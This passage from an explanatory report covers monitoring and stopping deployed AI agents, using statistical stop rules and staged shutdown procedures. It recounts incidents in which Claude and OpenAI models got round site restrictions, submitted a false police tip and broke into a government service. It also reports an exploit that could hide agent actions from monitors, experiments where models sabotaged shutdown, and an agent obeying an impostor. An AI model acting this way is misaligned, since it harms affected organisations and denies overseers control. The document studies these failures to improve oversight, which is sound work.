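| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Accuracy of statements about customers' legal rights |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on people | Differences in refusals between groups of customers |

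The categories can help find gaps in a plan, but they do not replace release conditions. A company could monitor a dozen signals in every category and still fail to detect an over-limit refund.

Human factors came up more in the workshop than in the literature, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That fits the problem of reviewers who approve by reflex, which improving the model would not expose.

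Monitoring is difficult partly because it lacks trusted standards. One participant told the researchers that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another said it was unclear what anyone planned to do after detecting an anomaly. These complaints correspond to the claim and the response in a monitoring plan. Participants and papers also described measures that suit only one use, results that vary from run to run, and suppliers that release new features faster than customers can learn to monitor them. Companies share little information about incidents, and a firm that builds on someone else's model often cannot see inside it. Competitive pressure, paperwork, cost and a shortage of qualified staff also make monitoring harder.

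NIST's *New Report* lists how often to monitor as an open question, along with whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk and how to combine automated and human checks. Where harm accumulates at a known maximum rate, a team can calculate the interval from the loss it is willing to accept, as in the refund example. This method doesn't work for slow changes, such as a gradual decline in the quality of the agent's explanations, because they have no clear point of failure.

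NIST AI 800-4 lists problems drawn from experts and papers. It does not compare monitoring methods, so an organisation cannot use it to work out which method would have caught a given failure. The best recent evidence on that question comes from incidents at two AI developers.

### How long Anthropic and OpenAI took to notice

The incidents at both developers occurred during testing, training or internal use, and none involved an agent that a customer had deployed. The incidents show how well large companies monitored their own models, which sometimes had fewer safeguards than the released products.

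Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

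Most of these cases happened in evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* identifies one from internal use, in which a model working for a company researcher used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying. In most of the cases, the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Individual steps, such as reading a settings file that a website sends to every visitor, can look harmless, so a reviewer may need to see the whole sequence to recognise that the model is evading a restriction.

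The false police tip shows how long detection can take. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police, written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person near the scene. The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the department's crime centre. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

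The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, so a monitor that checked only for breaches of those instructions would not have flagged the action. Complaints could not have revealed it either, because the spam filter kept the tip from the people who might have objected. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This is more dependable than a better monitor for these tests, but a company whose agent needs the internet to do its job cannot do the same.

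OpenAI's case involved a more serious intrusion. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that in June its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the details. OpenAI was running an experimental model without its full safeguards and did not intend to release it. The model's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

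The model entered the service on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the government 84 days later, on 10 September, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says*. OpenAI staff discovered the activity after roughly eight weeks, in mid-August, during a review of past activity begun after another incident, at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI says it spent the remaining four weeks establishing the facts. It then wrote to a public inbox. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI accepted it should have done more to notify the government promptly.

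OpenAI could act on its model from mid-August, but the agency that had to secure the website and replace any exposed credentials didn't learn of the problem until September. If an agent can affect other people's systems, its monitoring plan needs a separate time limit for notifying them and a contact who will read the message.

Three other Australian bodies were affected, and one of these cases shows why developers need to define the claim before choosing the signal. OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system in Victoria. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's own policy. The log can show every query, but without a rule about exposed keys, reviewers can't use it to determine whether the agents did anything wrong.

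OpenAI says its current monitors would have detected the June activity and paged a team for urgent review. It can test this by running the old transcripts through the new monitors. If the monitors flag the activity, that would be reassuring about a repeat of the same behaviour but much less reassuring about new kinds, since the engineers knew what they were looking for. OpenAI also blocked live internet access in these research environments and paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models.

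These delays may not be typical, even for developers, because the sample leaves out incidents that remain undetected. Generalizing from them to customer deployments is even harder. A refund agent has a handful of tools and one ledger to check, so it is much easier to monitor than a research model that browses the web, but the company that runs it may have nobody whose main job is to read transcripts.

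### What outside reviewers could establish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

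An approval depends on why the agent's risk was rated low. If the agent is safe because it cannot yet do much damage, a more capable model can invalidate the approval without triggering any monitor for misbehaviour. The plan would then also need to track capability, for example by repeatedly testing what the model can do.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They assessed a description of the monitoring and did not try to defeat the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

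In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to work inside the company with access to code, documents and staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

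A reviewer who had only a written description of the monitors would probably have missed the exploit. A company with a refund agent is unlikely to get two outside researchers for three weeks, but it can ask an employee who did not build the monitor to spend a day trying to get a wrong refund past it.

### Privacy and cost

Monitoring can harm customers. Customers mention addresses, illnesses and money troubles in refund requests, and a log of every conversation is another copy of this information that someone could leak or misuse. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review logs without invading users' privacy. Removing names is not always enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Chan and others that the times and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its users.

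Linking each signal to a claim answers part of the objection, because the company can then stop collecting data it doesn't need for checking any claim. The check for over-limit refunds uses an amount and a transaction number, and the check on account access compares two identifiers, so neither requires anyone to read a conversation. When checking a claim does require reading conversations, the company can read only a random sample and the tickets that an automated check has flagged, restrict who may open them, and delete them after a fixed period.

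The conflict remains because nobody can judge whether the agent misled a customer without reading what it wrote, and early deletion can destroy the evidence for a failure that surfaces later. A company that deleted its transcripts after 60 days could not have used them to investigate an incident that took 72 days to find. The company should therefore keep transcripts for longer than the longest detection delay it expects. If the law or its promises to customers require a shorter period, the release decision should state what the company gives up.

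The other common objection is cost, which is a fair objection to human review. If the agent handles 1,000 tickets a week and each takes four minutes to read, reviewing them all takes about 67 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. Reviewing a random sample of 100 takes less than seven hours. Reviewers would notice from that sample if a tenth of decisions were wrong, but they would usually miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 tickets. The company can use automated checks on every transaction to look for rare, serious errors, since these cost little to run once built, and keep human reviewers for decisions that need judgement.

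Any comparison between the agent and the staff it assists or replaces should include the remaining expense of monitoring. An agent that saves 50 hours of work a week but needs 60 hours of monitoring is not worth running in that form. The company could remove the agent's refund tool and let it only answer questions, which would make three of the four checks in the monitoring plan unnecessary.

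## How much evidence should it take to stop an agent?

The monitoring plan for the refund agent disables the refund tool after a single payment above £50 but allows three wrong decisions in a weekly sample of 100 tickets. The payment limit is an event condition, which is met by a single occurrence. The weekly sample has a rate condition, which is met only when there are so many failures that chance is unlikely to explain them.

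### One event or a rate

An organisation should stop an agent after one event if a second would be intolerable, or if the first proves that a control has failed. Whether a second is tolerable depends on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. For example, if the agent has disclosed a customer's address, a company that waits for more disclosures to estimate the rate is accepting irreversible harm to more customers. One completed £60 refund is also enough to stop the agent, even though it does little damage, if the authorisation service should have made it impossible. The refund shows that the service has failed, and the next one could be £6,000. A stop condition based on the failure rate suits failures that are small, recoverable and expected occasionally, such as a £30 refund that breaks company policy.

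Counting failures also works badly when a few of them cause most of the harm. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that this is common with agents. If 99 failures cost £10 each and one costs £10,000, the £10,000 failure accounts for 91% of the loss but only 1% of the failures.

Two proposals treat some failures more strictly than others. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) divides an agent's rules into hard and soft ones. A single violation of a hard rule is a breach, but the agent may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps. By default, Srivastava would stop the agent after one completed harm that is severe or irreversible, but would have the team fix the fault and retest after repeated near misses.

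A single over-limit request should stop the refund agent only if it was completed. If requests that the authorisation service had blocked also stopped the agent, anyone who could plant a note in a ticket could shut it down. Blocked requests are better suited to a rate condition, since a sudden increase may mean that someone is attacking the agent. A classifier alarm is not enough to stop the agent either, because it shows only that the event may have happened.

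### What a clean record can rule out

Before release, the organisation often has no failures to count. Suppose the agent fails each task independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* tasks in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely, so a clean record counts against high rates. At confidence level *c*, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had a probability of only 1 − *c*:

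(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *c*, so *p* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/*n*. The table shows how many clean trials it takes to bring the bound below three limits.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, one-sided 95% bound | Clean trials, two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 368 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,688 |

A one-sided bound allows a 5% chance of underestimating the failure rate. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, so 0.05 becomes 0.025 in the formula and the upper bound is higher. For 60 clean attempts, the one-sided bound is 4.9% and the two-sided bound is 6.0%, the figure Srivastava reports for the refund agent. Either is legitimate, but the organisation has to choose before the test. Otherwise, a team with 30 clean attempts and a limit of 10% could choose whichever bound let it pass.

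The same formula gives the size of a useful pilot. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 tasks, a pilot of 500 tasks has about a 39% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Even if all 500 tasks succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. A 95% chance of seeing the failure requires 2,995 tasks. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4,740 tasks in total to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 0.1%.

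Real pilots are often smaller. If a company receives 1,000 tickets a week, a pilot on 5% of them for 30 days covers about 214 tickets. The company would have a 19% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tickets, and would need more than a year to reach 2,995 tickets. Many of the tickets also won't involve refunds, so they can't be used to estimate how often a refund goes wrong. Pan and colleagues stress that a count of failures can be turned into a rate only if someone has recorded the matching exposure, such as task-hours or tool calls.

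A pilot of ordinary size can measure common failures but not rare ones. For rare and severe failures, the company has to rely on forced tests of its controls and on caps that limit the damage. Forced tests produce far more attempts per day than customer use does.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

After release, someone usually checks the agent's failure rate every day. Suppose the company runs a statistical test each morning on the previous day's tasks, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the days are independent and the agent's failure rate hasn't risen, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. The company should expect about 1.5 false alarms a month on average.

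If each test uses all the data collected so far, instead of only that day's data, the tests share data and the false-alarm rate grows more slowly. It still rises well above 5%, and with enough tests a false alarm becomes practically certain. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms from repeated testing in a common setup, where a language model scores a product's answers and a test on the most recent scores runs after every new one. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of 60 detections came before the change.

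Checking results repeatedly can also make an agent seem better than it is. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a team that watches a reliability dashboard and releases the agent once the number looks good enough. An ordinary confidence interval assumes the team chose the sample size in advance, so it overstates the evidence when the team stops at a favourable moment.

A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error rate among the looks. With thirty looks and a total of 5%, each test is allowed an error rate of about 0.17%. This works, but it makes each test less sensitive, and the company has to know in advance how many times it will look.

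### Testing after every task

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, avoids this problem. It compares two failure rates and lets the company check after every task. Suppose the refund agent is acceptable if it fails on 0.1% of tasks and unacceptable if it fails on 0.5%. The company tolerates a 1% chance of stopping an acceptable agent (the false-alarm rate, α) and a 10% chance of clearing an unacceptable one (the miss rate, β).

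The test keeps a running score. Each task changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one:

- After a failure, the score rises by ln(0.005/0.001) = 1.609.
- After a success, it falls by ln(0.999/0.995) = 0.00401.

The company stops the agent when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50. It clears the agent when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.29.

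One failure outweighs about 400 successes. Two failures add only 3.22 to the score, which is less than the 4.50 needed to stop the agent. Three add 4.83, which keeps the score above 4.50 if there have been no more than 81 successes. The company therefore stops the agent at the third failure if it comes by task 84. If the third comes later, the company stops the agent at the fourth if it comes by task 487, or at the fifth if it comes by task 889. The company clears an agent that has had no failures after 572 tasks.

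This verdict means that the data fit a failure rate of 0.1% much better than 0.5%, not that the rate is shown to be as low as 0.1%. After 572 clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still 0.52%. If the true rate lies between 0.1% and 0.5%, either verdict is possible.

Sequential testing saves time, since this test takes roughly 1,000 tasks on average at either of the two rates, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 2,100. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes the same method for testing agents before release. In its example, an agent should pass 90% of its tests and may have dropped to 80%. A fixed-size test needs about 109 trials, and the sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent still passes 90%. For an agent that has dropped to 80%, *AgentAssay* gives an average of 34, but Wald's standard approximation yields about 54 with the same settings, which is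 still about half the fixed-size test's total.

### Monitoring with no end date

Wald's test assumes a constant failure rate and ends once it reaches a decision, but a deployed agent may work well for months and then get worse. The company could ignore the lower boundary and keep updating the score, but 10,000 tasks without a failure would lower it to about −40. It would then take 28 failures in quick succession to trigger the alarm.

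The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which dates from the 1950s, fixes this by never letting the score fall below zero, so a long run of successes does not delay a later alarm. With the same steps and a threshold of 4.50, an agent whose failure rate stays at 0.1% triggers a false alarm about once every 62,000 tasks on average. If the rate jumps to 0.5%, the alarm comes after an average of about 1,000 tasks and five failures. At 1,000 tasks a week, that means one false alarm about every 14 months and about a week to detect a real change. A higher threshold would make both times longer.

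No monitor can run forever, react promptly to every change and never raise a false alarm. Engineers therefore judge change detectors by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses one such detector, CUSUM, to track how surprising each step of an agent's run is compared with healthy runs, which takes about 200 microseconds per step. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies five detectors to long conversations and picks, for each detector, the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms on unchanged conversations within a set limit. A company can calibrate its own monitor in the same way, using records from a period when it knows the agent was working well.

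Anytime-valid methods give a stronger guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines such a monitor as one whose probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most α, however often anyone looks. One way to build it is to start with one unit of imaginary money and bet part of it on each task being a failure. If the odds are fair for a failure rate of 0.1%, the money won't grow on average while the agent fails no more often than that. The chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is then at most 1%, so the company can stop the agent if it does.

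Bhardwaj and colleagues show that with the best fixed bet, this method uses exactly the same score as Wald's test. Against a failure rate of 0.5%, each failure multiplies the money by 5 and each success multiplies it by 0.996. A hundredfold gain requires the third failure by task 58 or the fourth by task 460, which is slightly stricter than the earlier limits. A badly chosen bet delays the verdict but doesn't increase false alarms. In their simulations, which tested whether an agent system was reliable enough, the average time to a verdict ranged from about 15 to about 404 tasks, depending on the bet.

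A single bet that runs for months has the same weakness as Wald's score, because it loses its money during a long healthy period. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) therefore start a new bet at every observation and add up the winnings. This limits how often false alarms occur, but it no longer limits the chance of ever having one. Their monitor also learns what to look for as data arrive, which helps when nobody knows in advance how text might change.

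One test of the learning monitors used clinical notes that an AI system drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The learning monitors detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. But many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes. A change detector responds to improvement as readily as to deterioration, so an automatic rollback triggered by this one could have restored the worse version.

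### When most alarms are false

The calculations so far assume that the company knows whether each task failed. Often it has only a classifier that flags suspicious actions. If harmful actions are rare, most alarms from even a good classifier will be false.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million actions, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. At 1,000 actions a week, staff would see about ten alarms a week and a real one about every eleven weeks. They would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before a real one came.

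Catching more harmful actions would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the classifier caught every harmful action, only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one harmless action in 11,000.

A second check on flagged actions can help a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it passes on 81 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms are real. That independence is doubtful if both checks use the same model. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 6,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another running the same model. Each agent failed on nearly 40% of tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of tasks, but both failed on 36%. The first agent's errors may have caused some of the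 second's failures, but agents that worked separately also tended to fail on the same tasks. A person, or a rule that compares the refund with the order, is likely to make different mistakes from the classifier's.

A single flag from such a classifier is therefore a poor reason to stop an agent, even when one real case of the harm it is meant to detect would justify stopping. The company needs a quick way to confirm the flag.

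### What distorts the count

The formulas treat each task as independent evidence, but failures often cluster. For example, a faulty help page can mislead the agent on every ticket about one product. If 3,000 tasks without a failure consist of 300 batches of ten nearly identical requests, they count as closer to 300 independent tasks, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% instead of 0.1%.

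Pan and colleagues show the effect in reports from self-driving test cars in California, counting exits from autonomous mode as failures. In an analysis that treated the exits as independent, Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the exits were independent. After adjusting for this extra variation, the researchers found a trend indistinguishable from zero.

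Anytime-valid methods tolerate only some forms of dependence. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested one on systems that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. On artificial data that met the method's assumptions, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data that nobody had tampered with, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although its guarantee would have allowed about seven. Real data can change by themselves, so some of these alarms may have been justified. But the monitor also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data with no change, when the monitored system was updating itself as it ran. A company should therefore run its monitor on a known healthy period and count the alarms before relying on a theoretical guarantee.

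An agent's failure rate can rise because its mix of tasks has changed. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of simple tickets and 1% of complicated ones. If 10% of tickets are complicated, it fails on 0.19% overall. If a product recall raises the share of complicated tickets to 40%, the overall rate rises to 0.46%, although the agent has not changed. An alarm would be correct, since more customers are affected, but restoring an earlier version would not help.

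An average can also hide a problem. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. Separate monitors mean more tests, so Li requires stronger evidence from each one to keep the total false-alarm rate the same.

If a language model grades the agent's work, a drop in the scores may mean that the supplier has updated the grader. Li proposes having the grader regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Only a change in the grader can shift those scores. In tests with a real change of model version, this method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs.

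A wrong refund may come to light only when a customer disputes a payment weeks later. If the company counts recent tasks as successes because nobody has complained yet, the agent will look better than it is. Counting a task only after complaints have had time to arrive is safer, but it makes the monitor slow. At 1,000 tasks a week, a four-week wait and a failure rate of 0.5%, about 20 failures will have happened before the first one counts. The company can also use an earlier signal, such as staff regrading, and later check how well it predicted disputes.

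### Stopping too early and too late

AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* describes how Amazon's service for running AI models can act on alarms without waiting for a person. If any alarm goes off during the monitored part of an update, the service returns completely to the old version. If five independent alarms each had a 1% chance of going off falsely during an update, the service would undo about 5% of good updates.

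The example alarm in AWS's guide uses the average rate of rejected requests in each of the two most recent ten-minute periods, which filters out brief spikes. It counts errors from the old version as well as the new one, so a fault in the old version can cancel a good update. It also treats missing data as a sign that nothing is wrong. This may suit a service with little traffic at night, but if an agent can pay refunds, missing monitoring data is itself a reason to restrict it.

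An automatic response can do more damage than the problem it was meant to fix. In Han and Qu's study, each alarm told the forecasting system to adapt faster and partly reset itself. On weather data, repeated alarms made a brief disturbance about twelve times worse for one model. With two other models, the errors grew out of control in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this mainly to the reset, and conclude that the system lacked a response that does only limited damage when the alarm is wrong.

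The right threshold depends on the costs of both errors. Let *q* be the probability that the agent is really faulty, *L* the further harm if a faulty agent keeps running, and *C* the cost of stopping a healthy one. Stopping is the better choice when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which means when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a day without the agent costs £500 in extra staff time and a faulty agent would do £4,500 of damage, the company should stop it when the probability of a fault reaches 10%. If the damage could reach £500,000, it should stop at about 0.1%. Severe harms therefore justify stopping on much weaker evidence. Weaker evidence is also enough when the response is cheaper. With the classifier above, where 0.9% of alarms are real, stopping the whole agent at each alarm makes sense only if the harm would be more than 111 times the cost of stopping. Holding just the flagged action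 for a person to check might cost £2, and would be worthwhile if the action could do more than about £222 of harm.

The figures for *C* and *L* are estimates, and the company has an incentive to get them wrong. It pays for the extra staff, while customers may bear much of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will stop too late. Stopping can also hurt customers, and *C* should include that harm. For example, switching off an agent that blocks stolen bank cards lets thieves keep spending.

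## How is a running agent stopped?

An alarm often doesn't justify switching off the whole agent, so an organisation needs several responses ready. The table lists seven for the refund agent, from narrowest to widest. The details are invented, and each time limit starts when the decision-maker learns of the trigger.

| Response | Trigger | Decision-maker | Time limit | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
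| Block one action | Request for a refund above £50 | Authorisation service, automatically | Before payment | The agent makes a request within the limit |
| Pause one task | Fifth refund to one customer in a week | Monitoring software, automatically | Before the next action | A reviewer confirms that the company owes the money |
| Remove a tool | One completed refund above £50 | Payments duty manager | 30 minutes | Engineers repair the control, testers retest it, and someone approves the agent again |
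| Require human approval | Four wrong decisions in a weekly sample | Refund policy manager | One working day | Two weekly samples pass |
| Restrict some users | Planted notes from a group of new accounts | Security duty officer | One hour | Staff verify the accounts |
| Suspend a version | One disclosure of another customer's data | Security duty officer | 15 minutes | Engineers fix the cause, and a new release decision covers the repaired version |
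| Withdraw the model | A serious fault that appears in every version | Head of customer service, or the security duty officer if the head is unreachable | Four hours | A new release decision covers a repaired or different model |

Narrow responses, such as blocking only some users, have to exist before anyone needs them. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality, as the legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*.

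Some products now let customers choose how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and that also blocks the agent's credentials. Many agents offer less control. The 2025 index of 30 agents by researchers at Cambridge and other universities found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others run autonomously but had no documented stop option, and some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents or withdraw the deployment. Since two thirds of the agents had some documentation, Perez seems too harsh in citing the index as evidence that developers disclose almost nothing about stop features. However, a documented stop button may not cancel jobs that the agent has already queued, so a buyer should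 test it before relying on it.

### From stopping models to stopping agents

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out an early version of this toolkit for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. They wanted developers to be ready for dangers that pre-release tests had missed or that appeared later as people found new ways to use a model. A developer could restrict certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove capabilities or features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The developer could also combine these measures, for example by cutting off everyone except essential users on an approved list, such as emergency services.

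Their process has four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, decides who has authority and agrees fallbacks with customers. In monitoring and analysis, the developer finds incidents and separates them from false alarms. In execution, the developer contains the harm, starts to fix the cause, alerts the authorities and moves customers to their fallbacks. In recovery and follow-up, the developer considers whether to restore the service, how to compensate customers, and why earlier checks missed the problem.

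This toolkit works only if the developer controls access, so it does not cover models that anyone can download. It is also limited to the developer's options. A developer can cut off a model but usually does not control what a customer's agent has already started. Later work on agents addresses this gap. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors those servers use, and the power supply. Different firms often control these places, and a halt at any one leaves something running. For example, if the supplier stops the model, the payment provider can still process a refund request it has already received.

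### Interrupting a single task

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes how to intervene while an agent is working. In this design, the first plane is a policy engine that decides what the agent may do, and the other four carry out its decisions through controls on the network, identities, devices and data. The engine checks the agent at seven points, from forming a plan to sealing the record, and can interrupt it in six ways.

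| Interruption | What happens | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The task waits until a stated condition is met | The engine rechecks whether the agent still has authority to pay |
| Escalate | A person or a system with more authority decides | A manager reviews a plan to refund 40 customers |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | The agent can open this order but no others |
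| Modify | The engine changes an action before it takes effect | The engine replaces a card number with a reference code |
| Defer | The action waits for another check, up to a deadline | The refund waits for the warehouse to confirm a return |
| Rollback | The task returns to an earlier point, and compensating actions offset what the agent has done since | The company recovers a refund that the agent paid twice |

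An outright refusal counts as a permanent pause. Tallam considers the first of the seven points, when the agent forms its plan, the most powerful because the engine can observe the most there and intervening is easiest. The last chance to block an action without repairing anything is the "action commit", when a tool call leaves the system and begins to have effects outside it. After that, somebody has to offset the effects, if that is possible.

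Tallam argues that the six types cover every intervention a company would need, but has not proved it. In tests, the engine made each decision in a few millionths of a second. Nobody has yet tested the full design on a working agent.

An action can also stop being justified after it is approved but before it is carried out. In an example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a $7,200 revision to a claim arrives after the software has allowed the payment. The revision cancels the earlier permission, and the software holds the payment or passes it to a person. The software applies fixed rules to recorded values without consulting a language model, so the same record always leads to the same decision. If an action seems poorly supported by the evidence, the software escalates it if it is irreversible and otherwise only monitors it.

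### A stop in order

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies the order in which to carry out a stop. For the refund agent, a sensible order begins with the steps that prevent the most new harm:

1. Block new actions outside the model. The payment gateway rejects every refund request from the agent, whatever the model writes.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. Some systems accept a key for a while after its owner has cancelled it, so staff should check that the old key no longer works.
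3. Halt queued jobs and delegated agents. The agent may have scheduled a refund for midnight, or passed a complaint to another agent that has its own credentials. The company needs a list of everything the agent has started, kept by software the agent cannot edit.
4. Bring half-finished work to a safe state. For each open ticket, a member of staff decides whether to complete or cancel what the agent began. They need their own access to do this, since the agent's no longer works.
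5. Preserve the logs, along with the prompts, memory and settings in use at the time. Cutting the power can destroy logs, so the company should copy them to separate storage while the agent is running.
6. Switch to a fallback, such as human staff, a web form or an earlier version. An earlier version is suitable only if it doesn't share the fault.
7. Notify those affected, including customers, staff and any outside organisation whose systems the agent touched. O'Brien and colleagues would first contact customers who use the service for something safety-critical.

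Different people can do several of these tasks at once. A customer whose refund is stuck should not have to wait until staff have closed every other ticket to get an update.

### Why the agent's cooperation should not matter

A company could instead tell the agent to stop, but a language model treats an instruction as just more text to take into account. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when this instruction was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) than in the user's message.

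The situations were artificial and the models are no longer the newest. In a set of more realistic scenarios that Perez also cites, the comparable rate was about 16%. Neither figure measures how often agents in ordinary use would resist. An agent can also be dangerous without resisting, if it misreads an instruction to stop or finishes a long series of steps before reaching it.

An agent can be stopped whatever its model writes, because the model only produces text and an ordinary program turns that text into actions. An operator can revoke the agent's credentials or cut its connections. This works only if the agent cannot change these controls, so an agent that manages a company's user accounts should have no power over its own account.

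Agents can also obey people they shouldn't. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. A stop order therefore needs proof of who sent it. Existing login systems can provide this if staff send the order to the controls rather than to the agent.

### When stopping does damage

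An abrupt stop can itself cause harm. In a chemical plant, cutting the power mid-reaction can release the heat and pressure that the process was containing. Perez also recounts the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. But it had been supplying the air brakes, and the driver had not applied enough hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

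Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause harm. If the agent has cancelled a customer's order but not yet paid the refund, the customer is left with neither the goods nor the money. On a larger scale, O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in industries that have come to depend on it.

This is a good reason to avoid an unplanned shutdown, but a weak reason not to block new refunds for an hour. Safety standards for machinery distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop. In the same way, a company can decide in advance which of an agent's actions to cut off and which to let finish. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

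Some agents do work that cannot pause, such as constantly adjusting equipment, so a fallback has to take over before the agent stops. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some areas it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

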